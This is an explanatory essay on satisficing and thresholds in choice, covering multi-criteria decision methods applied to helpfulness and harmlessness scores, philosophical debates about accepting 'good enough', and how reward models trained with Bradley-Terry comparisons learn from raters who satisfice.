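*On the meaning and measurement of maximization* defines maximization as the goal of making the best choice, however a person pursues it. In *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword*, Cheek and Ward (2019) measured this goal separately from the strategy used to pursue it. They found that the goal was associated with positive experiences of choice and the strategy with negative ones. Other psychologists have proposed shorter or different scales, and research using one of them suggests that maximizers may not be particularly unhappy. The unhappiness found in earlier studies may therefore have more to do with how people search than with wanting the best.

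### What stopping early reveals about values

Schwartz and colleagues describe satisficers as people who still prefer better options and can give up an earlier choice if they later come across something better. The laboratory results fit this description. The students choosing among sums tended to move to larger amounts even when those amounts were still below the estimated threshold, although a person who cared only about reaching the threshold would have had no reason to. In the snack study, participants without a time limit chose the highest-rated snack they had seen 84% of the time. If all acceptable snacks had been equally good to them, they would have had no reason to favour the highest-rated one.

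These experiments used money and snacks, however, and people nearly always prefer more money and can easily say which snacks they like best. Caplin and colleagues assumed that students preferred larger amounts, and needed that assumption to tell a good switch from a bad one. Thresholds in what people value are more plausible elsewhere. A passenger who wants to reach the airport before check-in closes may not care whether they arrive forty minutes early or fifty. An experimenter could not detect this indifference just by seeing the passenger book the first suitable train. They would need to offer a free swap, as with the tenant's flat, and these experiments did not offer one after people had stopped searching.

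## How does multi-criteria decision research use thresholds?

Most of the experiments above had a single measure of value, such as dollars or a snack's rating. Multi-criteria decision analysis deals with choices with several measures of value and no obvious way to combine them, such as the cost, noise and safety of a new road. Its analysts have worked with thresholds since the 1950s, both to describe how managers decide and to help them do it.

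Suppose a developer must choose one of three answers a language model could give to the same request. Each answer has two scores from 0 to 10, one for each of two measures.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it. All three answers are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another improves one measure and worsens the other. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) points out that Pareto optimality only identifies which options to avoid. To choose among the rest, people need something more, such as weights, priorities or thresholds.

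### Why no weighted sum picks B

The commonest method is to give each measure a weight and add up the results. If *w* is the weight on helpfulness, then

score = *w* × helpfulness + (1 − *w*) × harmlessness.

A scores 2 + 7*w*, B scores 7 − *w* and C scores 9 − 4*w*. B matches or beats A only if *w* is at most 0.625, and matches or beats C only if *w* is at least 0.667. No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never wins. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the winner changes from C to A at about 0.636.

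The reason is the shape of the set of options. On a graph with helpfulness along the bottom and harmlessness up the side, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximizing the score means sliding that line outwards to the last position where it still touches an answer. That answer is always at a corner of the outline that a rubber band would make if stretched around the points. At a helpfulness of 6, the straight edge from A to C is at a harmlessness of 7.25. B has the same helpfulness but a harmlessness of only 7, so it lies slightly inside the edge and no weight selects it. If B scored 7.5 for harmlessness, it would be a corner, and a weight of 0.62 would select it.

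*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses the same geometry to explain why training a language model on fixed weights can miss good compromises. *ParetoHqD* (2025) adds that if the whole frontier of Pareto-optimal options curves inwards, fixed weights can select only its two ends.

A developer who can randomize between answers can fill in the dent. Giving answer A a quarter of the time and C otherwise averages 6 for helpfulness and 7.25 for harmlessness, which beats B. The planner in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* may also randomize, so its options never have dents when measured by their averages. But with the mixture of A and C, one user in four would get an answer that scores 2 for harmlessness, so the mixture is better than B only if meeting a threshold on average is enough.

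A weighted sum also lets a gain on one measure make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, one extra point of helpfulness pays for a point of harmlessness, whether harmlessness falls from 9 to 8 or from 2 to 1. Someone can reject that fixed rate without adopting a threshold. Among the alternatives reviewed by da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, is the geometric mean, which the United Nations uses in its Human Development Index. The lower one score falls, the more the other must rise to compensate. If helpfulness has two-thirds of the weight, the formula is

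score = helpfulness^(2/3) × harmlessness^(1/3),

and B wins with 6.3, against 6.1 for C and 5.5 for A. So, as with the bakery owner who held prices, picking B doesn't rule out a utility function.

### Floors and priorities

The conjunctive rule accepts an option only if it passes every threshold:

accept *x* if *x*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢ for every measure *i*.

This is Simon's 1955 rule for several goals. With thresholds of 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, the rule accepts both B and C and doesn't choose between them.

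A developer who needs a single answer can set a threshold for one measure and maximize the other:

maximize helpfulness, subject to harmlessness ≥ 6.

This selects B. Any harmlessness threshold above 2 and up to 7 also selects B, so the developer doesn't have to set it precisely. SITAlign, the method for steering language models described earlier, has the same form.

The lexicographic rule ranks the measures by importance. It picks the option that is best on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break a tie. In symbols, *x* beats *y* if *x*₁ > *y*₁, or if *x*₁ = *y*₁ and *x*₂ > *y*₂. A wins if helpfulness comes first, C wins if harmlessness comes first, and B loses either way. The rule is extreme, because when harmlessness comes first, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a harmlessness score that is lower by 0.01. *Goal Programming* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2010)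 traces the rule's well-known incompatibility with utility functions to this kind of jump in the ranking.

Analysts often soften the rule by giving each priority a target. For example, "First get harmlessness to 6, then get as much helpfulness as possible" selects B. Long lists of priorities tend to add little, though, because if only one option is best on the first priority, the other priorities have no effect. González-Pachón and Romero cite a check of more than twenty published applications. All but one had at least one redundant priority level, and more than a quarter of all the goals made no difference to the result.

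### Aiming for targets

Goal programming replaces pass-or-fail thresholds with targets and measures how far each option misses them. The operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed it from a 1955 paper, written with a colleague, on a pay formula for executives at General Electric. In their own later survey, Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, describe goals that one tries to meet "as closely as possible". Each measure has an equation

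*x*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ,

where *t*ᵢ is the target, *n*ᵢ is the shortfall and *p*ᵢ is the excess. When more is better, only shortfalls matter, so the analyst gives each a weight *w*ᵢ and minimizes Σ *w*ᵢ*n*ᵢ.

Suppose the targets are 7 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, with equal weights. The total shortfall is 4 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. B can win because C gets no credit for harmlessness above 6. If both targets were 10, every point would count, so the method would be equivalent to a weighted sum and B would lose whatever the weights. Another version minimizes the largest single shortfall. With both targets at 10, that shortfall is 8 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so B wins again.

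Goal programming, like satisficing, gives no credit for exceeding a target. But the connection is looser than González-Pachón and Romero suggest when they present satisficing as the philosophy behind modern goal programming. Charnes and Cooper first used the name in 1961 for finding a compromise when a set of requirements could not all be met, and the weighted version is equivalent to maximizing a utility function that adds up a value for each measure.

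Because of that feature, the method can return a dominated answer. If we add an answer D that scores 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, both B and C dominate it. But if the targets are also 5 and 6, B, C and D all have zero shortfall, and the method may return D. If the analyst penalizes excess as well as shortfall, the method will choose D, because only D hits both targets exactly. Simon's decision maker would also take D if it came up first. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, report that specialists strongly criticized goal programming on these grounds.

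González-Pachón and Romero think the critics were "making a mountain out of a molehill". An analyst can add a last step that maximizes the total surplus over the targets, which rules out D. They also mention engineering problems in which the Pareto-optimal designs are unstable, so a sensible engineer might prefer a stable design that is dominated. Strictly, stability was a missing measure in these problems, and an option may look dominated only because nobody scored the way in which it is good.

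### Improving on the aspiration level

*A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) imagines a boss who gives the staff an aspiration level for each objective. If the levels are out of reach, the staff get as close as they can. If the levels are just within reach, the staff meet them exactly. If the staff can exceed the levels, they keep improving the plan. In Wierzbicki's later account, staff who followed Simon's model would stop once they met the levels. Wierzbicki called continuing to improve the plan "quasi-satisficing", and meant it as a specification for software whose user sets the aspiration levels.

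The boss's levels form a reference point *r*. The software then maximizes an achievement function, which in its simplest form is

*s*(*x*) = minᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) + ε × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ),

where ε is a small positive number. The first term is the smallest surplus, or the worst shortfall if there is one. With a reference point of 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, and ε = 0.01, the results are:

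| Answer | Helpfulness surplus | Harmlessness surplus | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | −4.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0.03 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

B wins because it exceeds both levels, while A's high helpfulness can't make up for its shortfall in harmlessness. The ε term matters when the smallest surpluses are equal. Without it, C and D would tie at 0, although C dominates D.

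Moving the reference point also lets the user reach options that weighted sums miss. If the user sets it at B's own scores, B gets 0 and every other answer gets less. Wierzbicki proved that this works even when the set of options is not convex. The only exceptions are options where a small loss on one measure would allow a gain more than 1 + 1/ε times as large on another. For ε = 0.01 that is a factor of 101, and few people would want to keep an option when such a trade is available.

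The two repairs can rank options differently. Goal programming's extra step would rank C above B because C's total surplus is 3 and B's is 2. Wierzbicki's function ranks B above C because B's surplus is more even. The thresholds don't determine how to compare options that meet all of them, so somebody still has to decide how to count the surplus.

Both repairs also depend on the scores measuring what people want. If they do, choosing D over C is a waste. But if the scores are only proxies, C may not be better than D, and searching for more surplus adds the kind of optimization that a satisficing system might be meant to avoid.

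### Vetoes

The ELECTRE methods, which date from the 1960s, compare options in pairs and don't need to put the measures on a common scale. According to Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, one option outranks another if enough of the measures support it and none strongly opposes it. In a simple version, *a* outranks *b* if

the total weight of the measures on which *a* is at least as good as *b* is at least *s*, and

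*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ ≤ *v*ᵢ for every measure *i*.

Here *s* is the required majority, and *v*ᵢ is the veto threshold, the largest deficit that other measures can outvote.

Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.4, the required majority is 0.6, and the veto threshold for harmlessness is 4. Without the veto, A would outrank B and C because it is more helpful than either. But A trails B by 5 points on harmlessness and C by 7, so the veto prevents A from outranking them. B outranks C because B is more helpful and only 2 points less harmless.

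A is still a candidate, however. The criteria favoring B and C over A carry only 0.4 of the weight, so neither outranks it. The analyst would drop C and tell the developer that A and B are incomparable. The veto applies to the gap between two options' scores and doesn't set a minimum for either. If A's only rival scored 8 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, A would win without triggering the veto, even though it scores only 2 for harmlessness. A developer who wants a minimum has to add one, or use one of the ELECTRE methods that sort options into categories on their own merits.

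Figueira and colleagues think the methods suit problems with more than five measures, though two are enough to show how a veto works. One weakness they list is that adding or removing an option can reverse the order of two others. Another is that *a* can outrank *b*, and *b* outrank *c*, without *a* outranking *c*. In 2010 they knew of no convincing way to turn the comparisons into scores, which *Electre-Score* (2019) aims to provide.

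### Near misses

Suppose the model produces another answer, E, that scores 9 for helpfulness and 5.9 for harmlessness. A strict threshold of 6 rejects E in favour of B, which is three points less helpful. The rule treats E like A, although E misses the threshold by a tenth of a point and A misses it by four points. If different raters would disagree by more than a tenth of a point, whether E passes is largely luck. The Multidimensional Poverty Index similarly records whether a person falls below each threshold but not how far, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues note.

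Analysts can respond by making the threshold gradual. In goal programming with targets of 7 and 6, E's total shortfall is only 0.1, so E beats B. The target can also be a range. For a United States Coast Guard programme against oil spills, Charnes and Cooper describe a goal of monitoring 20% to 40% of oil transfers, with penalties that grow at different rates outside that range.

ELECTRE makes its comparisons more gradual with two further thresholds. A difference smaller than the indifference threshold doesn't count, one larger than the preference threshold counts in full, and one in between counts in part. Figueira and colleagues give an example with four equally weighted criteria. One option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the other scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The weighted sum favours the first by 8.125 to 8.100, despite its low last score. If the second option's 7.3 becomes 7.5, the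 weighted sum favours the second. With an indifference threshold of 1 and a preference threshold of 2, the same change leaves support at 0.75 for the first option and 0.80 for the second. So a tiny difference can also change which option a weighted sum favours when the totals are close.

The drawback of softening a threshold is that it allows trade-offs again. In the goal-programming example, an answer with 7 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness has a total shortfall of 1, the same as B, so falling a point below the harmlessness target is no worse than falling a point below the helpfulness target. A strict cut-off therefore makes sense when something really changes at the line, as with a lethal dose or a legal limit, but is harder to defend when the line is a round number someone chose on a rating scale.

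### The price of a threshold

A developer who requires a harmlessness of at least 7 gets B, and one who requires at least 7.5 gets C. C is one point less helpful than B, but the developer can't tell that from the requirement alone. With weights, the trade-off is explicit. A weight of 0.6 on helpfulness means that one point of helpfulness is worth 1.5 points of harmlessness, and anyone who finds that rate unacceptable can object before the choice. This is why da Silva Vieira and colleagues think that weights chosen by the people affected can make a decision more legitimate.

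One answer is to show people the trade-offs before they commit to a threshold. In the procedure that Wierzbicki proposed, the user names a level for each objective, and the software returns a Pareto-optimal option close to those levels or better. It also raises each level in turn, keeping the others fixed, and returns the alternative it finds. The user can then see what they would have to give up to get more of each objective, and accept an option or change the levels. The procedure only shows trade-offs near the levels the user named.

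Another answer is that people may have no exchange rate between their goals to reveal. Selten's decision makers never combine their goals into one, and Figueira and colleagues deny that weights have a "true value" in the decision maker's mind. But they say the same of veto thresholds, so this argument doesn't show that thresholds are any more real than weights.

People may still need to specify less about their preferences when they use thresholds. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, observe that satisficing is well defined even when several measures trade off in complicated ways, while maximizing may require more information about preferences. This advantage holds as long as any acceptable option will do. If B and C are both acceptable but the developer cares which one users get, the developer has to decide how much helpfulness a point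 of harmlessness is worth, which the thresholds had made unnecessary.

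## Is a threshold what people want, or a way to save effort?

People who settle for an acceptable option usually have a practical reason, such as a deadline or a long list of other things to do. Philosophers disagree about whether they need one. Most hold that passing up something better is rational only as a means to a further end, such as saving time. A few hold that "this is good enough" can justify a choice by itself, even when the better option has no extra downside. Michael Slote, the best-known defender of the second position, admits in *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004) that it is "decidedly the minority view".

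### Turning down a better price

Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, describes a house seller with a firm bid that seems good enough. The buyer believes the seller is out of town and doesn't expect a reply for three or four days. The seller's agent points out that the seller can therefore wait to see if a higher bid arrives without losing this one, but the seller accepts at once. Slote stipulates that the seller isn't anxious about losing the buyer and doesn't find the business unpleasant. The seller can even agree that more money would make them better off, but has no interest in finding out whether they could get it. Slote sees nothing irrational in that.

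Simon wrote that a firm with several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best one it knows of. Slote goes further and thinks people sometimes knowingly reject the better option. In one of his examples, an office worker who had a good lunch and isn't on a diet ignores the free snacks in the fridge beside the desk, even though the worker would enjoy one. In another, a fairy-tale hero with one wish asks for enough money to live comfortably, and turns down more when the wish-granter offers it.

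Slote thinks people make such choices because the extra is much more than they need and they are fine as they are. To show that people treat these as reasons, he looks for cases where nothing else is at stake. Many people who could have two free copies of the morning paper take only one. A hotel guest who already has a copy declines to exchange it for an identical one. In both cases the person is equally well off either way, so the reason only has to settle a tie. Slote finds it implausible that lack of need could settle ties but never outweigh a gain. But something can settle ties without being a reason to give up a gain, as a coin toss does.

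An economist may object that the seller is still maximizing, because a utility function that ranks a quick, sufficient sale highest fits this seller. Slote answers that what people want can differ from what makes them better off. Someone who dies to save others may be acting on their strongest preference without pursuing their own greatest good. The economist's point doesn't refute Slote's claim, which is about well-being. However, an AI system that learns from preferences could treat the seller's moderation as one more preference.

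### What would justify taking less?

The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Slote's chooser has a reason to take what is good enough, but no reason to take it instead of something better. Schmidtz (1992) makes the same point in *Rationality within Reason* with a seller who receives satisfactory offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time and prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by calling it satisfactory, because the larger is satisfactory too.

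Slote replied to Pettit that people often choose without a reason to prefer one option, such as when they take one of two equally good staircases to the same party. That reply doesn't help with offers that differ by $10,000. He also replied that for a moderate person, "much more than I need" is itself a reason against the larger option, which fits the fairy-tale wish better than the house sale. In a footnote, Slote accepts that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may simply take the $90,000. He says that holding out for more can look like "grubbing", but accepting a higher price already offered doesn't.

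So Slote's lectures don't commit him to taking the lower of two firm offers. The dispute is still over whether the seller should keep looking. Slote's reason for stopping is that looking is unattractive, but a critic can count that as a drawback of looking.

Critics also doubt that anyone can imagine waiting for a better offer without risk. Schmidtz argues that accepting quickly seems sensible because turning down a good offer is risky in a real housing market. We can't stipulate that the risk is gone and still rely on that intuition. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that a seller who wants no more money for themselves could give the extra to charity.

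Schmidtz thinks people should satisfice often, because they have many goals and limited time. A shopper who hunts for the best toothpaste wastes an afternoon, and one who tries to calculate when to stop may waste it too. But Schmidtz thinks the value of satisficing is always instrumental. People accept less than the best in one part of life so that their life as a whole goes better.

Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, presents defenders of thresholds with a dilemma. If people may always choose an option simply because it is above the threshold, they may buy the worse ice cream even when the premium one costs the same and is no more fattening, which seems wrong. The rule is more plausible if it applies only in some circumstances. For example, a shopper who has just paid for the worse ice cream needn't go back for a refund when a delivery of the premium one arrives. But then the bother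 of going back seems to justify keeping the worse one, and a maximizer can include that bother in the calculation.

In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker argues that defenders and critics of satisficing are partly discussing different cases. Some people settle for less because something else matters too, such as a promise, a relative or a dislike of haggling, while others were only ever aiming for enough. According to Tucker, nearly all the defences, including Slote's, support the first kind of settling, while the objections target the second.

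Tucker defends the second person by arguing that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. Suppose someone can choose between a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being and one with 9,000,001. The extra unit justifies choosing the better life, but Tucker suggests that it may not require that choice, because the other life is already excellent. Below the threshold, an improvement would both justify and require choosing the better option. Critics who insist that people must always choose the better option, unless something else counts against it, are assuming what they set out to prove.

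As Tucker admits, this reply removes an objection but doesn't give a positive argument for thresholds. The example is also appealing partly because of the size of the difference. If the choice were between 9 million units and 18 million, the rule would still permit choosing the life with 9 million, and far fewer people would find that obvious.

The kind of threshold also matters. Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, considers what we owe other people if what matters is how they feel. He finds a fixed threshold attractive because someone who already feels fine has no claim on us to make them feel better. He rejects a threshold set as a share of the best available result because it would allow us to relieve only a reasonable percentage of someone's intense pain when we could relieve all of it without sacrificing anything.

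### Staying where one is

Patricia Greenspan defends thresholds by looking at when a person chooses. In her example, as *We Are Optimizers* retells it, she is on holiday on the Italian Riviera and gets the chance to go to Rome. She would be happier in Rome, even allowing for the hassle of the journey, but she is content and stays. She would have had every reason to pick Rome while planning the holiday, but she thinks that now she already has something good, she may rest content with it.

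*We Are Optimizers* replies that staying may be the best choice. Suppose a traveler on the Riviera has seven days left, and a day there is worth 10 while a day in Rome is worth 12. The journey takes one day, and the hassle subtracts 2. Going to Rome is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, and staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, so a maximizer has no reason to move.

The two options tie on these numbers, so the case can't settle whether Greenspan is right. With fourteen days left, Rome is worth 13 × 12 − 2 = 154 and the Riviera 140. A maximizer would then leave for Rome, while Greenspan would allow the traveller to stay. Many people would still find staying reasonable, but the trouble of moving may be influencing them. Schmidtz points out that people who keep moving to better houses bear the burden of moving every time and never settle in long enough to enjoy the benefits, so a habit of contentment can leave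 them better off.

A clearer test is to offer the traveller a swap that takes no effort, like the one offered to the tenant. We can ask whether they would still stay if they could wake up in Rome tomorrow with their bags already unpacked.

### Deciding how long to decide

Selten's argument that nobody can optimize a whole decision procedure is a version of what philosophers call the regress problem. In Thorstad's example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement could first choose between a rule of thumb and a detailed calculation, and would then have to decide how much thought to give that choice.

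The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that people escape endless deliberation by satisficing, so that at some level they stop deliberating and act. Thorstad doesn't see how this helps, because satisficing requires an aspiration level, an order in which to look at the options and a way to revise the aspiration level, and people can deliberate about each of these too.

Simon held that an action is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad tests this view on a conference guest who looks for a hotel room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast. The guest passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely acceptable one near the top of the price range. The booking is rational by Simon's standard because the guest deliberated appropriately. Yet the guest would probably change the booking if shown both rooms.

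Thorstad therefore judges each level separately. The booking is rational only if no other room would have been better, and the method is rational only if no other method would have done better, counting the effort it takes. The guest used a good method but made a bad booking. The regress does no harm, because each level has its own answer whether or not people have settled the levels above it. Most people can deliberate about only the first few levels anyway.

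By this solution's standard, people act irrationally all the time without being able to know it. To soften this, Thorstad allows that a satisfactory choice may be highly rational even if it isn't fully rational. He also assumes that a booking should be judged against the best room, which Slote disputes. The regress gives people a reason to use rules of thumb when they deliberate, but it doesn't settle whether they would want the better room if they could have it without any effort.

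### Do coherence arguments force people to maximize?

A different argument for maximizing starts from consistency. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between gambles. It has four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
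- **Continuity:** if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A.

Anyone who meets all four has preferences that fit some utility function U, in the sense that

they like A at least as much as B exactly when the expected value of U is at least as high for A as for B.

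The theorem doesn't imply that the person calculates anything, and it doesn't restrict which outcomes U can value. Take a seller with step-shaped values, who ranks gambles only by their chance of bringing in at least $80,000. The seller can compare any two gambles this way, and the ranking is transitive. If gamble B's chance lies between those of gambles A and C, some mixture of A and C has the same chance as B. If A has a higher chance than B, mixing each with C in the same proportion keeps A ahead. The seller therefore meets all four conditions, even though their utility function is flat above the threshold.

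This also answers a consistency argument in *We Are Optimizers*. Five firm offers arrive together, each 20% higher than the last, and a seller takes the fourth. If the seller prefers the fourth to the third because it is higher, consistency seems to require preferring the fifth to the fourth. But suppose the offers are $50,000, $60,000, $72,000, $86,400 and $103,680, and the seller wants $80,000. The seller then prefers the fourth to the third because only the fourth is enough, and is indifferent between the fourth and the fifth. The argument works only against a seller who always prefers a higher price.

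The case that people *should* meet the theorem's conditions comes from money-pump arguments, not from the theorem itself. Suppose someone prefers the Alps to Rome, the Riviera to the Alps, and Rome to the Riviera. They have a ticket to Rome and will pay $10 for each swap to something they prefer. After three swaps they hold the Rome ticket again and are $30 poorer. This can't happen to the seller with the fixed threshold, who will pay to get from below $80,000 to above it but never pays to swap one sufficient price for another.

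A threshold defined as a share of the best available option is less safe than a fixed one. Suppose a seller accepts anything worth at least 90% of the best available offer. With offers of 100 and 92, the seller may take 92. If someone then proposes replacing 92 with 84, the seller may accept that too, because 84 is more than 90% of 92. Each step satisfies the rule, but the seller ends up with an offer they would have rejected if 100 had still been available. This inconsistency is another reason, besides Hurka's example of pain, to prefer fixed thresholds.

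People with incomplete preferences violate the first condition, and they differ from people with a flat utility function. Someone might be unable to rank a teaching job at home against a research job abroad. Adding $1,000 to the teaching salary improves that job, but they still can't say whether it beats the research job. If they had been indifferent between the two, the raise would have made them prefer the teaching job. A person with a flat utility function wouldn't see the raise as an improvement at all above the threshold.

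Incomplete preferences can also cost someone money. The person could swap the better-paid teaching job for the research job, and then swap that for the original teaching job, losing $1,000 a year. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse. Tenenbaum notes that even philosophers who favour maximizing often doubt that rational people must have complete preferences. He adds that many goals are vague. Someone who wants to run a marathon one day may have no particular year or finishing time in mind, so there may be no best plan. They can still tell that some plans would be good enough and that they could wait too long.

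### When searching becomes cheap

When searching takes a lot of effort, it makes little difference whether a threshold saves effort or expresses a value. Schmidtz observes that a satisficer and a careful optimizer may stop at the same point for different reasons. If searching becomes easier, only the optimizer has to change where they stop.

Take the earlier seller, whose offers range evenly from 0 to 100 and cost 2 each. The best threshold was 80. If an AI assistant can find and check buyers for 0.02 an offer, the same formula gives a threshold of 98. The average proceeds, after paying for the search, are:

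| Accept offers of at least | Each offer costs 2 | Each offer costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 89.9 |
| 98 | −1 | 98 |

If the seller chose 80 only to save effort, an assistant that stuck to that figure would leave them about 8 worse off on average. It should keep searching, or at least tell the seller that the reason for the figure no longer applies. If the seller needs 80 for their next home and doesn't care about getting more, the assistant should stop at the first offer that reaches it. Holding out for 98 would take about fifty offers instead of five and gain nothing the seller values.

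Slote's seller is a harder case. If they only dislike holding out for more themselves, the assistant can do it for them and bring back a firm offer of 98, which Slote says a moderate person can accept. If they don't want anyone holding out on their behalf, the assistant should stop at 80. Greenspan's traveller would want the assistant to look for options like Rome when it plans the holiday, but wouldn't need it to interrupt a contented week on the Riviera to propose a move.

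All these people might give the assistant the same instruction, "get me at least 80". The assistant can find out which of them it is working for by asking, for example, whether the seller would take 98 instead of 80 with no extra work or delay. Thorstad's hotel guest would probably say yes to such a question, and the hero with the modest wish would say no. But a yes applies only if getting the better result really involves no extra work or delay. Finding fifty offers may now take little effort, but if they arrive at one a day, the seller still has to wait seven weeks.

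## What does a reward model learn from people who satisfice?

An assistant that works for one house seller can ask whether 98 would be better than 80. Developers train a reward model on recorded choices and can rarely ask such questions, so they have to assume something about how people chose. Satisficers don't fit the usual assumption, which is that people tend to choose the better response, and do so more reliably when the difference in quality is larger.

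### The two standard formulas

In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person chooses option *c* with probability

P(*c*) = e^(β*r*(*c*)) / Σ e^(β*r*(*c*′)), summed over all available options *c*′.

Here *r*(*c*) is the option's reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they nearly always choose the best option.

With only two options, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

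P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))),

where the scale of the scores takes the place of β. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the most common basis for training reward models. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

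Few people defend the formula as a description of human psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that it is useful because it gives a simple training objective, and that it doesn't imply that human values are a single number.

### Is Boltzmann choice a form of satisficing?

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the Boltzmann model already describes satisficers. They start from Simon's idea that people pick an option above a threshold, and represent that threshold by an average. If the best option is worth *r*max, a satisficer earns *r*max − ε on average, where ε is the shortfall the satisficer accepts.

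Many patterns of choice have the same average. Jeon and colleagues select the least predictable one, which has the highest entropy, to avoid assuming anything more about the person. This pattern follows the Boltzmann formula, by a standard result from statistical physics, with exactly one β for each shortfall ε. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β. They conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann choice are equivalent.

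We can test this on four options worth 0, 4, 6 and 9. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 who is equally likely to pick either acceptable option averages 7.5. A Boltzmann chooser has the same average if β is about 0.344.

| Option's worth | Satisficer's probability | Boltzmann chooser's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The Boltzmann chooser takes an unacceptable option 14% of the time and takes the 9 almost three times as often as the 6. The satisficer does neither. Someone who takes the 9 five times out of six and the 0 otherwise also averages 7.5, but it would be odd to call that person a satisficer.

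The mistake in the argument is replacing the threshold with an average. Simon's rule applies to every choice, so the constraint should be that the person never goes below 5. The least predictable pattern that meets this constraint is an even split between the 6 and the 9, which is what the satisficer does. Jeon and colleagues are right to maximize entropy, but they do it under the wrong constraint. Their result is a good model of someone whose mistakes lose a known amount of value on average.

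Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach the same formula from another direction. Their chooser starts with habitual probabilities *p*₀ and moves to new ones *p* that maximize

Σ *p*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and here represents the effort of departing from habit. If every option is equally habitual, the solution is the Boltzmann formula above. Ortega and Braun note that we can read it as the most random behaviour with a given average utility, or as the behaviour with the highest average utility within a limit on information processing. The second reading describes a maximizer with limited computing power, and neither reading contains a threshold.

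### Comparisons can reveal a threshold

The Boltzmann chooser in the table did badly because we fixed the rewards at 0, 4, 6 and 9. A reward model isn't given these numbers. Its training can settle on any scores that fit the choices, and some scores may fit a satisficer's choices well.

Suppose a rater with a threshold of 5 compares every pair of these options. The rater sometimes makes mistakes, so they choose an acceptable option over an unacceptable one 95% of the time. In all other pairs, they choose each option half the time. Bradley-Terry fits these choices with a gap of ln 19, or about 2.94, between the acceptable and unacceptable options, and no gap within either group. Scores of 0, 0, ln 19 and ln 19 reproduce all six probabilities exactly. The learned reward has two levels, like Simon's step function.

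*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition for an exact fit. Each response must be assignable a positive strength *h* such that the odds of *a* beating *b* are *h*(*a*)/*h*(*b*) for every pair in the data. Here the strengths are 1 for the unacceptable options and 19 for the acceptable ones.

A rater with two thresholds can break this condition. Suppose they sort responses into poor, adequate and excellent, and pick the worse response 5% of the time whenever two responses are in different groups. The better response then wins at 19 to 1 in every such pair. But if excellent beats adequate and adequate beats poor at 19 to 1 each, Bradley-Terry implies that excellent beats poor at 361 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then settles on the closest Bradley-Terry model, where "closest" depends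 on how often each pair appears in the data. If all three kinds of pair are equally common, that model ranks the groups correctly but predicts 91% for neighbouring groups and 99% for excellent against poor, when the true rate is 95% for both.

A reward model can learn this rater's threshold, but not whether the 9 is better than the 6. If the rater has step-shaped values, there is nothing more to learn. But if they would have accepted a free swap from the 6 to the 9, the reward model has missed something they want, and a language model trained on it gets no extra reward for writing the better response. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, because both kinds of rater choose the 6 and the 9 equally often.

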